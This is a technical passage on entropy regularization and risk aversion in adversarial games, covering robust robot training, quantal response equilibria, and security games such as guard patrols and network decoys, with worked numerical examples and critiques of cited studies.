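Most methods for regularized training give both players the same temperature, although the mathematics doesn't require it. A designer can soften a player in three ways, which have different effects. Adding noise to the adversary's choices makes it a weaker training partner, adding noise to the learner's choices keeps several of its actions in use, and making the learner averse to risk prepares it for something worse than the play it expects.

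### Noise on one side only

In the foot-guarding game at temperature 1, the outcome depends heavily on which player has the noise:

| Who is noisy | Learner guards left | Adversary pushes left | Learner's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 25% | 25% | 0.75 m |
| Only the learner | 27% | 0% | 0.73 m |
| Only the adversary | 52% | 25% | 0.48 m |
| Both | 51% | 26% | 0.49 m |

As in the two-by-two game, noise in the adversary causes nearly all the damage. A noisy adversary reacts weakly when the robot favours its strong left side, so the robot favours it more. If only the robot is noisy, a perfect adversary exploits this habit at once. In that case, below a temperature of 0.91, the robot plays exactly its minimax strategy, and its noise affects only how the adversary plays.

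Learner noise can do more harm than this, because it puts some probability on actions that the minimax solution never uses. In the game with a safe plan, a fast plan and one dangerous attack, a noisy learner at temperature 3 facing a perfect adversary takes the fast plan 5% of the time, which lowers its worst case from −1 to −1.4. Adding harmless attacks doesn't change that figure. With 1,000 attacks, applying the same temperature to the adversary instead lowered the worst case to −10.

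The exploitability bound splits in the same way, into $\tau\log n$ for noise in a learner with $n$ actions and $\tau\log m$ for noise in an adversary with $m$ attacks. A designer who wants entropy only to stabilize training can therefore try applying it to the player with fewer actions. Damping one player stops the circling in the $xy$ game, but slowly. With a step size of 0.1 and a penalty strength of 0.2, 500 steps bring the players about 12 times closer to the solution when one is penalized, compared with 1,800 times closer when both are.

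### Risk aversion as a penalized adversary

A risk-averse learner gives up some average payoff to avoid bad outcomes. Let $\rho(b)$ be the probability with which the learner expects attack $b$, and $w_b$ its average payoff against that attack. The entropic risk measure, a standard tool in finance, replaces the learner's expected payoff with

$$C_\theta=-\frac{1}{\theta}\log\sum_b\rho(b)\,e^{-\theta w_b}.$$

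The exponential gives low payoffs extra weight, and the logarithm turns the result back into units of payoff. The number $\theta$ sets the strength of the risk aversion.

The same quantity is the solution to an adversary's problem:

$$C_\theta=\min_\nu\Big\{\sum_b\nu(b)\,w_b+\frac{1}{\theta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu,\rho)\Big\}.$$

Here the adversary may replace the expected play $\rho$ with any other mixture $\nu$, but it pays a penalty that grows with the KL divergence between them. To see why the two formulas agree, let $Z=\sum_b\rho(b)e^{-\theta w_b}$ and define the tilted distribution $\nu_\theta(b)=\rho(b)e^{-\theta w_b}/Z$. Writing out the divergence between $\nu$ and $\nu_\theta$ and dividing by $\theta$ gives

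$$\sum_b\nu(b)\,w_b+\frac{1}{\theta}\mathrm{KL}(\nu,\rho)=-\frac{1}{\theta}\log Z+\frac{1}{\theta}\mathrm{KL}(\nu,\nu_\theta).$$

The last term is never negative and equals zero at $\nu=\nu_\theta$, so that is the adversary's best choice, and what remains is $C_\theta$.

Suppose a robot expects to walk 10 metres with probability 90% and to fall at the start with probability 10%. As $\theta$ grows, the value of this gamble moves from the average to the worst case:

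| Risk aversion, per metre | Adversary's probability of a fall | Average at that probability | Penalty | Value to the learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| approaching 0 | 10% | 9.00 | 0 | 9.00 |
| 0.1 | 23% | 7.68 | 0.73 | 8.41 |
| 0.3 | 69% | 3.09 | 3.35 | 6.44 |
| 1 | 99.96% | 0.00 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 10 | 100% | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| infinite | 100% | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 |

If the robot had assigned zero probability to falling, no amount of risk aversion would have made it account for falls, because the penalty for shifting any probability onto them would be infinite.

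With $\theta=1/\tau$, $C_\theta$ is also the log-sum-exp objective for a logit adversary with prior $\rho$. Whether this counts as softening therefore depends on the designer's starting point. The penalty weakens a perfect adversary, but the same formula makes a learner that plans for average play more cautious.

Risk aversion does not change the minimax solution of a zero-sum game. In a minimax equilibrium, every attack the adversary uses gives the learner exactly the value of the game, so the learner faces no risk from the choice of attack. Any other strategy earns at most that value on average against the adversary's mixture, and risk aversion can only make it less attractive.

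Risk aversion in the learner undoes some of the softness of a noisy adversary. A logit adversary plays attack $b$ with a weight of $e^{-w_b/\tau}$, and the learner's risk aversion multiplies that weight by $e^{-\theta w_b}$, so the learner plans as if the adversary's rationality were $1/\tau+\theta$. At temperature 1 and $\theta=1$, the effective temperature is 0.5, and the worst case in the foot-guarding game improves from 0.48 to 0.61 metres. In the game with 1,000 attacks, at temperature 3, the same $\theta$ improves the worst case from −10 to −4.2.

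### What an entropy bonus protects against

The learner's entropy bonus corresponds to protection against an adversary that changes the rewards. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved this for a learner with no opponent. Take a single decision with $n$ actions, and let $\delta(a)$ be the amount by which someone lowers the reward for action $a$, with a negative number meaning a rise. Their definition leaves a constant free. If we set it so that unchanged rewards only just qualify, the bonus covers every change that satisfies

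$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_a e^{\delta(a)/\tau}\ \le\ 1.$$

The worst such change lowers the reward for action $a$ by $\tau\log(n\pi(a))$, where $\pi(a)$ is how often the learner takes it. The learner's average reward is then

$$\sum_a\pi(a)\,r(a)-\tau\left[\log n-\mathcal{H}(\pi)\right].$$

Since $\log n$ is constant, a learner that maximizes this worst case also maximizes reward plus $\tau$ times entropy.

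The guarantee covers fewer reward changes than the word "robust" suggests. The condition prevents the average reward across actions from falling, so lowering one reward requires raising others by at least as much in total. With two actions and a temperature of 1, a cut of 0.5 to one reward requires a rise of at least 1.05 in the other. The set therefore excludes lowering every reward together, as well as lowering one and leaving the rest unchanged. A larger constant would admit such changes but lower the guarantee for every policy by the same amount.

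Eysenbach and Levine illustrate the result with two actions worth 2 and 1. At temperature 1, the entropy-regularized learner takes the better action 73% of the time. The worst change that the result covers makes both actions worth 1.62, so the learner gets 1.62 whichever it takes. A learner that always takes the better action can get as little as about 1.31. With many decisions, the limit on changes applies on average over the states the learner visits, so an adversary can concentrate its changes on a few of them.

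McMahan, Artiglio and Xie (2024), in *Roping in Uncertainty*, extended the equivalence to games. They proved that the equilibria of a regularized game are the equilibria of a game in which each player fears the worst rewards from some set. For entropy, the set depends on the player's own policy. With the same choice of constant, the largest cut to an action's reward is again $\tau\log(n\pi(a))$, which is 0.23 for an action that a player with ten options always takes at temperature 0.1. (In their entropy example, the limit has the wrong sign, but their general formula gives this one.)

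A designer who wants to guard against a fixed range of reward errors needs a different regularizer. McMahan and colleagues show that penalizing a norm of the policy, which measures how concentrated it is, corresponds to guarding against errors of limited size, where the strength of the penalty is the limit. They also show that these robust equilibria are computationally hard to find in general, even when the original game is zero-sum, because each player guards against different errors and their interests are no longer exactly opposed. The problem becomes tractable if each player's penalty separates from the other's, as it does with entropy.

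Eysenbach and Levine also give a guarantee for changes to the environment's physics, but the learner has to train on a pessimistic reward, built from the logarithm of the original reward and the randomness of the environment. They say the method is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on. They also note that their set of changes differs from those usually used in robust control, so the guarantee may not carry over to them.

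In their experiments, an ordinary entropy bonus helped anyway. A simulated arm learned to insert a peg into a hole, and a search program then looked for the most harmful way to move the hole. Policies trained with and without entropy both succeeded nearly every time when the shift was small. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres, only the policy trained with entropy solved the task, since it had learned many routes to the hole instead of one. In another test, which moved a puck mid-episode, only the largest entropy coefficient protected against large shifts. This kind of robustness disappears if the designer lowers the temperature to zero.

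### Noise and risk aversion together

Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, combined the two ideas in the risk-averse quantal response equilibrium. With the entropic risk measure and an entropy bonus, a player with payoff matrix $R$ who faces an opponent's strategy $\nu$ solves

$$\max_\mu\ \min_{\nu'}\Big[\mu^\top R\,\nu'+\frac{1}{\theta}\mathrm{KL}(\nu',\nu)\Big]+\tau\mathcal{H}(\mu).$$

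Each player therefore has an imaginary adversary $\nu'$ that distorts the opponent's real strategy, so a two-player game becomes a four-player game. The players are averse only to randomness that comes from others, because an equilibrium may not exist if they are also averse to their own.

The main attraction is computational. In games that are not zero-sum, finding a Nash equilibrium is hard in general, and the temperature at which an ordinary QRE becomes tractable depends on the payoffs. Mazumdar and colleagues proved that enough risk aversion and noise together make the equilibrium tractable whatever the payoffs are. By fitting the parameters separately to each of 13 laboratory games, they also found values in this range that reproduce people's average play to within 1%. The separate fitting makes this close match weaker evidence than it would be if one set of parameters fit every game.

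Zhang and Mazumdar (2025), in *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics*, gave conditions under which the equilibrium is unique and changes smoothly with the payoffs. The four-player game has to be strongly monotone, which roughly means that the players' combined gradients always pull them back together at some minimum rate $\alpha$. If no payoff changes by more than $\Delta$, the strategies then move by at most

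$$\frac{2\left(\sqrt{n_1}+\sqrt{n_2}\right)\Delta}{\alpha},$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of actions. With two actions each and $\alpha=1$, payoff errors of 0.01 move the strategies by at most 0.057.

### When a small payoff error changes the equilibrium

In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) use a coordination game to argue that Nash equilibrium is too fragile for learning from estimated payoffs. Two players choose between A and B. Each earns 1 if both choose A, $g$ if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria, so an algorithm needs a rule for picking one. If it picks the one with the higher payoff, both players always choose A at $g=0.99$ and always choose B at $g=1.01$. In the logit QRE at temperature 1, the same change lowers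 each player's probability of choosing A only from 50.25% to 49.75%.

This smoothness comes with lower payoffs. The soft players choose almost at random and match only half the time, so they earn about 0.5 each, while players in either Nash equilibrium earn about 1. A lower temperature would help them coordinate, but it would also bring back multiple equilibria. At temperature 0.3 with $g=1$, there are three QREs, in which each player chooses A 95%, 50% or 5% of the time.

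Gonzales and colleagues call their equilibrium unique by construction, but this example has more than one equilibrium when risk aversion is weak. Their regularizer gives each player a unique best response to any given opponent strategy, but several pairs of strategies can still be best responses to each other. Zhang and Mazumdar's conditions rule this out.

The same game shows why risk aversion helps. Suppose the reward for matching on either option is $c$. Noise alone guarantees a unique equilibrium only if $\tau\ge c/2$, so higher stakes require more noise. If the players also have entropic risk aversion, the logit formulas have only one solution whenever $\tau\theta\ge1$, however large $c$ is. Higher stakes make a player respond more strongly to what the other seems likely to do, but they also make it more averse to a mismatch. The unique equilibrium is still an even mix, so the players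 are no better at coordinating.

The stability argument against Nash depends on general-sum games with several equilibria. In the coordination game, for example, two players who settle on different equilibria get nothing. Minimax strategies in zero-sum games can also jump, but the jump barely lowers the worst-case payoff, as in the example of the robot with two nearly equal gaits. The argument therefore applies more to cooperating robots than to a learner and an adversary with exactly opposed interests.

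### Regret, self-play and cross-play

Gonzales and colleagues built a learning algorithm around this equilibrium. It estimates the value of each joint action from $d$ features of the situation, adds a bonus where data are scarce, and solves for the risk-averse QRE at every state. They measure regret by adding up, over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, the most that any player could have gained in each episode by changing its policy. With high probability, it is at most

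$$\tilde{O}\!\left(L\,B\sqrt{K d^3H^3}\right)+KHe,\qquad B=H(1+\tau\log n).$$

Here $\tilde{O}$ omits logarithmic factors, $L$ measures how strongly risk in the environment amplifies errors, $n$ is the number of actions, and $e$ combines the errors in estimating risk and solving for the equilibrium.

When the bound is divided by $K$, its first term shrinks as the number of episodes grows, but its second stays at $He$ per episode, so more data cannot make up for a poor equilibrium solver. A higher temperature also weakens the bound by raising $B$, which with six actions is about $1.2H$ at temperature 0.1 and $2.8H$ at temperature 1. The gains counted in this regret include the players' risk aversion and entropy bonuses, so zero regret does not mean zero exploitability in the original game.

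They also prove that the equilibrium changes smoothly with the estimated payoffs, and more smoothly at higher temperatures. They set the softness with a precision $\epsilon=1/\tau$, so a larger $\epsilon$ means weaker regularization, but a later passage treats it as stronger. Their risk parameter is also used inconsistently, since larger values mean more risk aversion in the definition but less in the experiments.

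One experiment was a stag hunt on a 9×9 grid. Two players who both hunt stag get 4 each, a player who hunts hare always gets 2, and a player who hunts stag alone gets nothing. If the partner hunts stag 90% of the time, hunting stag earns 3.6 on average, but by the entropic formula a player with $\theta$ above 1.1 prefers hare. The trained players followed this pattern in self-play, where they trained and played with the same partner. The least risk-averse pairs earned about 60 in total by hunting stag, and the most risk-averse earned about 20 by hunting hare.

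The researchers then made the partner take a fixed action some of the time. The risk-averse hare hunters kept most of their score, while the stag hunters lost much of theirs. These results are fractions of each pair's starting score, which makes the cautious players look better than raw scores would. For example, a pair that keeps all of a starting score of 20 earns less than a pair that keeps 40% of 60, which is 24.

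Risk aversion lowered scores much less in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup in a cramped kitchen. Risk-averse and ordinary QRE players reached similar scores in self-play, while players trained with Nash equilibria learned more slowly and scored lower. When the partner took a fixed action 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse players kept 60 to 80% of their score. Players trained with Nash equilibria, ordinary QRE or little risk aversion kept less than 40%.

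In a test called cross-play, the researchers also paired players that had never met. Moderately risk-averse players earned about two to three times as much as their Nash-trained partners, while ordinary QRE players did about as well as Nash-trained ones. This suggests that the advantage came from risk aversion rather than noise. But partners share the reward for deliveries, so the gap between them presumably comes from rewards for individual steps, such as loading a pot, and does not show that the pair delivered more soup. The disturbed partners also followed a fixed habit rather than searching for the learner's weaknesses.

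### Entropy near a cliff edge

*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) describes a different way for entropy to protect a robot. If a learner avoids actions that lead to failure, it has fewer actions to choose from near the edge of a cliff than on open ground. With $k$ safe actions, its entropy is at most $\log k$, so an entropy bonus rewards it for staying where more actions are safe.

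They trained a pendulum and a one-legged hopper with a large penalty for falling over. The pendulum also earned more the closer it leaned to an angle that its motor was too weak to hold. Training had no disturbances, but in testing the researchers added random noise to every action. The table gives the average percentage of test episodes without a failure, over 25 training runs per temperature:

| Training temperature | Pendulum, noise up to ±1.0 | Pendulum, noise up to ±1.6 | Hopper, noise up to ±0.5 |
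|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 96% | 20% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 92% | 54% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 92% | 83% |

In these tests, each robot always took its policy's most likely action, so randomness in its actions cannot explain the results. Robots trained at the higher temperature had learned safer ways to move, with the pendulum standing more upright and the hopper taking smaller steps.

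Both robots earned less reward as the temperature rose, and some hoppers trained at high temperatures stood still. The hopper's results varied widely between runs. If the penalty for failure stays fixed, a high enough temperature outweighs it and makes the policy less safe. When robustness matters, Massiani and colleagues still advise against the common practice of lowering the temperature during training. Their evidence concerns random noise, so it does not show whether to lower the temperature when a trained adversary already supplies the disturbances.

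### Letting a network choose the risk aversion

A designer who uses entropic risk has to choose $\theta$, and one value may not suit every situation. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, start instead from a limit $\kappa$ on how far the real physics may diverge from the simulator. The worst average payoff within that limit is

$$\max_{\theta>0}\left\{C_\theta-\frac{\kappa}{\theta}\right\}.$$

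In the example of the robot that walks 10 metres or falls, a limit of 0.073 lets the adversary raise the probability of a fall from 10% to 23%. The formula reaches its maximum at $\theta=0.1$, where it gives $8.41-0.73=7.68$ metres, the robot's average distance at the higher probability of a fall.

Solving this problem at every step of training would be slow, so a neural network predicts $\theta$ from the current state. Kim and Sreenath call its output a temperature, but it acts like an inverse temperature, since a larger value means more pessimism. The algorithm samples possible next states, adjusts the predicted $\theta$ to respect the limit, and trains the learner on the pessimistic value. It also keeps simulators with different physical parameters and uses the logit formula with a prior to draw more often from those in which the learner does badly.

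They tested the method on a simulated drone that has to move a weight on a cable along a set path. The changed conditions had a weight of 0.5 kilograms and a cable of 1 metre, twice the maximum in training, along with stronger disturbances:

| Training method | Error, familiar conditions | Error, changed conditions | Crashes, changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
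| PPO with randomized physics | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| Training on the worst episodes (EPOpt) | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| The adversary of Pinto and colleagues | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| Predicted risk aversion and reweighted simulators | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

The errors leave out episodes that ended in a crash, so they probably understate the new method's lead. The crash rates are less certain. Kim and Sreenath say they used 20 episodes, but 12% of 20 is not a whole number. Also, a drone that crashes in 10% of episodes would still get through 20 without a crash about one time in eight.

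On a simulated walker, removing either the network or the reweighting made the learner less robust to changes in mass, friction and motor strength, and removing both reduced robustness the most. The version without the network still used risk aversion but searched for $\theta$ with a limited number of calculations, so that comparison tests the network as a faster way to find $\theta$ and does not measure how much risk aversion contributed.

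## Deciding how rational an adversary to assume

When a soft adversary represents a real opponent, the designer has to choose its temperature $\tau$ based on how they expect that opponent to behave. Researchers have studied this choice most closely in security games, which model guards, patrols and computer defences, with the learner as the defender and the adversary as the attacker. The literature mostly uses the rationality parameter $\lambda=1/\tau$, so a higher value means a more rational attacker.

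### Committing to a random defence

A security game is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds after observing it. The defender decides how often to guard each target. The attacker then picks a target, knowing these frequencies from observation but not where the guards will be on a particular day.

Suppose one guard protects a warehouse and an office. A thief gains 1 from a successful theft at either place and nothing if the guard is there. The owner loses 4 from a theft at the warehouse and 1 from a theft at the office. If the guard is at the warehouse with probability $x$ and otherwise at the office, the averages are:

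| | Thief's gain | Owner's loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Thief attacks warehouse** | $1-x$ | $4(1-x)$ |
| **Thief attacks office** | $x$ | $x$ |

A perfectly rational thief attacks the office whenever $x$ is above 1/2. The owner prefers this but also wants $x$ as low as possible, so the strong Stackelberg equilibrium (SSE) is $x=1/2$. The two targets are then equally attractive, and the SSE assumes that the thief breaks the tie in the owner's favour by attacking the office, for a loss of 0.50. The usual defence of this assumption is that the owner could guard the warehouse 51% of the time, which gives the thief a definite reason to prefer the office and raises the loss by only 0.01.

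The quantal Stackelberg equilibrium (QSE) replaces the perfect attacker with a logit one. Let $U^a_j(x)$ and $U^d_j(x)$ be the attacker's and defender's average payoffs when the attacker picks target $j$. The defender solves

$$\max_x\ \sum_j \sigma_j(x)\,U^d_j(x),\qquad \sigma_j(x)=\frac{e^{\lambda U^a_j(x)}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda U^a_k(x)}}.$$

The defender makes no errors here and, unlike in a QRE, allows for the way its own commitment shifts the attacker's choices. Solving this numerically for the thief gives:

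| Thief's rationality $\lambda$ | Best share of time at the warehouse | Owner's loss | Owner's loss with the SSE's even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 99% | 0.73 | 1.25 |
| 2.5 | 79% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.69 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 53% | 0.53 | 1.25 |

With the even split, the defender loses 1.25 on average at every $\lambda$, because a logit thief who values both targets equally attacks each half the time. A slight shift away from the even split does not solve this, because the thief picks the office only $e^{\lambda g}$ times as often as the warehouse, where $g$ is the gap between their values to him. For that ratio to reach 20, the gap must be about $3/\lambda$. For a thief with $\lambda=10$ that is 0.3, roughly the gap that the best defence in the table creates.

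The owner's loss is highest when the thief is moderately rational. A thief who chooses at random wastes half his attempts on the guarded warehouse, and a very rational one needs only a slight incentive to choose the office. The owner has to guard the warehouse heavily to steer a moderately rational thief towards the office.

### From laboratory thieves to harbour patrols

The first deployed systems, such as the one that scheduled checkpoints at Los Angeles International Airport, assumed a perfectly rational attacker. Researchers then tested that assumption with an online game modelled on the airport's eight terminals. Participants saw the reward, penalty and guarding probability at each of eight gates and chose one to attack. Three guards protected the gates at random.

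*A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Pita, John and colleagues, 2012) describes two early replacements, COBRA and BRQR. COBRA assumes the attacker may choose any target within a fixed distance of the attacker's best, and prepares for whichever of these is worst for the defender. It offers no protection against a choice just outside that distance. BRQR is the defender's best commitment against a logit attacker, or QSE. It did better than its predecessors in experiments.

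In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013) ran the game with 27 current and former members of an Israeli military intelligence unit. A quantal defence scored higher than one built for a perfect attacker in all 22 versions of the game, and the difference was statistically significant in 19. Even specialists therefore made enough mistakes that assuming perfect rationality lowered the defender's score.

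*Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) describes PROTECT as the first field use of a quantal model. The US Coast Guard used the system to plan patrols in Boston and later in other ports. In 2014, rangers in Uganda tested a related system against poachers.

### Decoys in a computer network

Rahman and colleagues apply the same idea to cyber deception, where a defender plants decoys for an intruder to attack. They point out that it is odd to assume a flawless attacker when the purpose of deception is to cause mistakes.

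In their game, the defender chooses at random which machine gets a decoy, and the attacker picks one machine to attack. If the attacker picks the machine with the decoy, the defender captures the attacker and gains five times what the machine is worth to the attacker. Otherwise, the defender loses ten times what the attacked machine is worth to the defender. Each player also incurs costs, which count as gains for the other. The game is not zero-sum, because the two players value the machines differently.

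The researchers used a network of 8 machines and an extended one of 16, which adds duplicates such as backup servers. The machines have real, documented software flaws, including Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging library. Their values come from versions 2 and 3 of a standard severity score, so there are four games in all. For the larger network, the results were:

| Severity score | SSE, if ties go the defender's way | The same SSE defence against logit attackers | QSE against an attacker with $\lambda=2$ |
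|---|---|---|---|
| Version 3 | −76.92 | about −77.4 | −77.28 |
| Version 2 | −63.09 | about −80 | −65.51 |

The third column explains most of the study. With version 3 scores, both defences put decoys on the same five machines in nearly the same proportions. The SSE defence leaves the attacker indifferent among three Log4Shell servers and two gateways, and the SSE calculation assumes an attack on a machine where the defender does best. A logit attacker picks each machine 20% of the time. If an attack on a server is worth −76.92 to the defender and an attack on a gateway −78.2, the average is

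$$\frac{3(-76.92)+2(-78.2)}{5}\approx-77.43,$$

which matches the scores that the researchers measured. With version 2 scores, the tie covers nine machines whose values to the defender range from −63.1 to −91.7, so the shortfall is about 17 points instead of half a point.

Rahman and colleagues prove this in general. Let $T$ be the set of targets tied for best under an SSE defence, and $D_j$ the defender's payoff if the attacker picks target $j$. As a logit attacker becomes perfectly rational, the SSE defence falls short of its promised value by

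$$\Delta=\max_{j\in T}D_j-\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j\in T}D_j.$$

Such ties are common, because an SSE defence often pushes the attacker to the point of indifference. In the warehouse game, $\Delta$ is 0.75.

To see what happens when the defender misjudges the attacker, the researchers computed QSE defences for six assumed values of $\lambda$, from 0.5 to 50, and tested each against attackers with the same six values. The QSE defence beat the SSE defence in all 144 combinations, 36 for each of four games. On the larger network with version 3 scores, though, the gain was only 0.03 to 0.49 points, with a mean of 0.19, on a score of about −77. The researchers call these margins modest. With version 2 scores, the table suggests a gain of around 14 points.

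The study's headline figures of 46% to 175% come from a different test. The researchers varied five features of the 16-machine game, such as the reward for a capture and the scale of the costs, trying five values of each. In all 25 configurations, a QSE defence planned for $\lambda=2$ beat the SSE defence against attackers at four levels of rationality. The researchers normalized the payoffs separately for each configuration and calculated the percentages relative to the SSE defence's score. These percentages depend on where the payoff scale has its zero. Adding 50 to every payoff would change every percentage without changing any strategy or absolute gain. The consistent direction of the result is therefore more informative than its percentage size.

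On the smaller network with version 3 scores, a moderately confused attacker did the most damage. The defender's best achievable score was −47.34 against an attacker with $\lambda=0.1$, fell to −51.19 at $\lambda=0.5$, and then rose towards the SSE value of −48.94 as $\lambda$ increased further. The warehouse game showed the same pattern.

The researchers also tested one fixed QSE defence, planned for $\lambda=2$, against 18 attackers, many of which did not follow the logit formula. It beat the SSE defence against 12 of them, including attackers with bell-curve errors and attackers who settle for any target close to the best. Its largest gain, 1.08 points, came against an attacker who breaks near-ties in the way that most hurts the defender. It lost by 0.12 to 0.24 points against four attackers who put most or all of their probability on a single best target, and effectively drew against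 the other two.

These results are good evidence that defenders shouldn't count on ties being broken in their favour. They are weaker evidence for the logit model, because the study did not test a defence designed for ties to be broken against the defender. The size of the tie effect depends on how one counts duplicates. An attacker who first chose between servers and gateways, and then picked a machine, would attack the gateways 50% of the time instead of 40%. The SSE defence's shortfall would then be 0.64 points instead of 0.51. Rahman and colleagues name a nested model of this kind as their next step.

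### Why zero-sum games have no tie-breaking gain

In a zero-sum game, the defender's payoff from each target is the negative of the attacker's, so targets that are tied for the attacker are also tied for the defender. All the $D_j$ in the formula are then equal, and $\Delta$ is zero.

Suppose the thief gains whatever the owner loses, which makes the warehouse game zero-sum. He is now indifferent between the targets when $4(1-x)=x$, which gives $x=0.8$, and the owner loses 0.80 whichever target the thief picks. This is the minimax solution, which guarantees that a thief who makes mistakes can do no more damage than a perfectly rational one.

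A defender who plays a QSE can still gain by exploiting the adversary's mistakes. Against a thief with $\lambda=1$, guarding the warehouse 93% of the time lowers the owner's loss from 0.80 to 0.71, but raises the worst-case loss to 0.93. This is the usual tradeoff when assuming an imperfectly rational adversary, and the tie-breaking argument gives no extra reason to accept it.

Many real conflicts are only roughly zero-sum. If the defender's payoff is always within $d$ of the negative of the attacker's, then the defender's payoffs at targets tied for the attacker differ by at most $2d$, so $\Delta$ is at most $2d$. When a robot is trained against an adversary that pushes it and receives exactly the negative of its reward, $d=0$, so the finding about decoys gives no reason to make that adversary less rational.

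### Estimating rationality from behaviour

The standard way to estimate $\lambda$ is maximum likelihood, which picks the value under which the observed attacks were most probable. Suppose the guard is at the warehouse 65% of the time, so the office is worth 0.65 to the thief and the warehouse 0.35. If 80 of 100 thieves attack the office, the estimate is

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{1}{0.30}\log\frac{80}{20}\approx4.6,$$

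with a 95% interval from about 3.0 to 6.3. If the owner had used the even split, the data would say nothing about $\lambda$, since logit thieves at every level of rationality would attack each target half the time.

The estimate also depends on what the thief has at stake. If a theft is worth 10 to him instead of 1, the same behaviour gives $\lambda\approx0.46$. The analyst therefore can't tell a careful thief after small prizes from a careless one after large prizes by behaviour alone. Virk and colleagues show how to separate carefulness from stakes in zero-sum games where both players have the same unknown temperature and the payoffs are a weighted sum of known features. The analyst must first fix the overall size of the weights. The weights and the temperature are then identifiable if play is not uniform and the observed choices provide enough independent equations to determine the weights.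 If the assumed size is wrong by some factor, the estimated temperature is wrong by the same factor, but the estimated relative importance of the features is still correct.

This ambiguity is harmless for a defender who stays in one game, because the attacker's choices depend only on $\lambda$ times his payoffs. It matters when someone carries an estimate from one game to another. Rahman and colleagues cite laboratory estimates between 0.5 and 2 as a guide to realistic values. Payoffs in those experiments ran from −10 to 10, while the attacker's payoffs in the decoy game run from roughly −40 to 110. A laboratory value of 0.77 would correspond to about 0.1 in the decoy game, well below the range they used to test misestimation. When two targets differ by 10 points, their "moderately confused" attacker, with $\lambda=0.5$, picks the worse one less than 1% as often as the better one.

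Estimates of $\lambda$ vary even when the payoff scale is constant. Pita and colleagues re-estimated $\lambda$ separately for 15 of their laboratory games and got values from 0.01 to 1.39. A statistical test still rejected the logit model in all 15. Haile and colleagues proved that QRE can fit any behaviour, but only when the modeller chooses the noise freely. The logit version has one parameter, so it can fail to fit, as it usually did in these experiments.

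One reason may be that people do not weigh risks by calculating expected payoffs. Nguyen and colleagues kept the logit formula but replaced the attacker's expected payoff from target $t$ with a weighted sum,

$$w_1x_t+w_2R_t+w_3P_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the probability that a guard is present, $R_t$ the reward for success and $P_t$ the penalty for getting caught. They set $\lambda$ to 1, since the weights already absorb it. Data from 33 people gave weights of −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15, which means that ten percentage points of extra guarding put attackers off as much as losing 2.7 points of reward. The new model's predictions were consistent with behaviour in 51% of 100 test games, against 8% for the ordinary logit model. Much of what looks like irrationality may therefore be an error in the modeller's account of what attackers want.

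Estimates from people may not carry over to AI attackers. In *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026) fitted logit QREs to human play in 12 two-player games and to play between six of OpenAI's GPT-5 models in the same games. The average KL divergence between the fitted model and observed play was 0.009 for people and 0.243 for pairs of AI models. Part of this gap may arise because the human data average over many people, which smooths out individual habits. Allowing the players' choices to be correlated, as the paper proposes, reduced the figure for AI models only to 0.235, so correlation explains little of the misfit.

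### Attackers who pretend or improve

An attacker who knows that the defender is estimating his rationality can make mistakes on purpose. Suppose the owner keeps the guard at the warehouse 65% of the time while collecting data. A perfectly rational thief would always choose the office and gain an average of 0.65 per attempt. If he imitates a thief with $\lambda=1$, he averages only 0.52. The owner then concludes that $\lambda$ is 1 and guards the warehouse 99% of the time, so the thief can switch to the office and average 0.99 per attempt. If he had always chosen the office from the start, the owner would have moved close to the even split and left him with about 0.5. Pretending therefore loses him 0.13 per attempt but later gains him about 0.49 per attempt, so each later attempt makes up for almost four spent pretending.

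An attacker can also improve honestly after the defender has fixed its strategy. The table gives the owner's loss when the thief's actual rationality differs from the plan:

| Owner plans for | Guard at the warehouse | Thief has $\lambda=1$ | Thief has $\lambda=10$ | Thief is perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda=1$ | 99% | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| $\lambda=10$ | 65% | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| $\lambda=100$ | 53% | 1.19 | 1.02 | 0.53 |
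| The worst case (maximin) | 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If the owner plans for $\lambda=1$ and the thief improves, the loss rises from 0.73 to 0.99. Planning for a much more rational thief prevents this but exposes the warehouse to error-prone ones. In the decoy game with version 3 scores, a wrong $\lambda$ hardly mattered because all the plans were nearly the same. This tolerance depends on the game, so a designer should check for it with a table like this one before relying on it. Rahman and colleagues modelled a single encounter and left out attackers who learn.

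Regularly re-estimating how rational the attacker is helps if the attacker improves, but an attacker can exploit this by behaving deceptively. If the defender suspects deception, the maximin strategy is safer because it uses no data about the attacker's behaviour.

### Limiting losses without a response model

MATCH, the method of Pita and colleagues, avoids estimating $\lambda$ at all. It assumes that the attacker picks his best target $j^*$, but limits how much the defender can lose if he picks another:

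$$U^d_{j^*}-U^d_j\ \le\ \beta\left(U^a_{j^*}-U^a_j\right)\quad\text{for every other target } j.$$

With $\beta=1$, a mistake by the attacker never costs the defender more than it costs the attacker. In the warehouse game this gives

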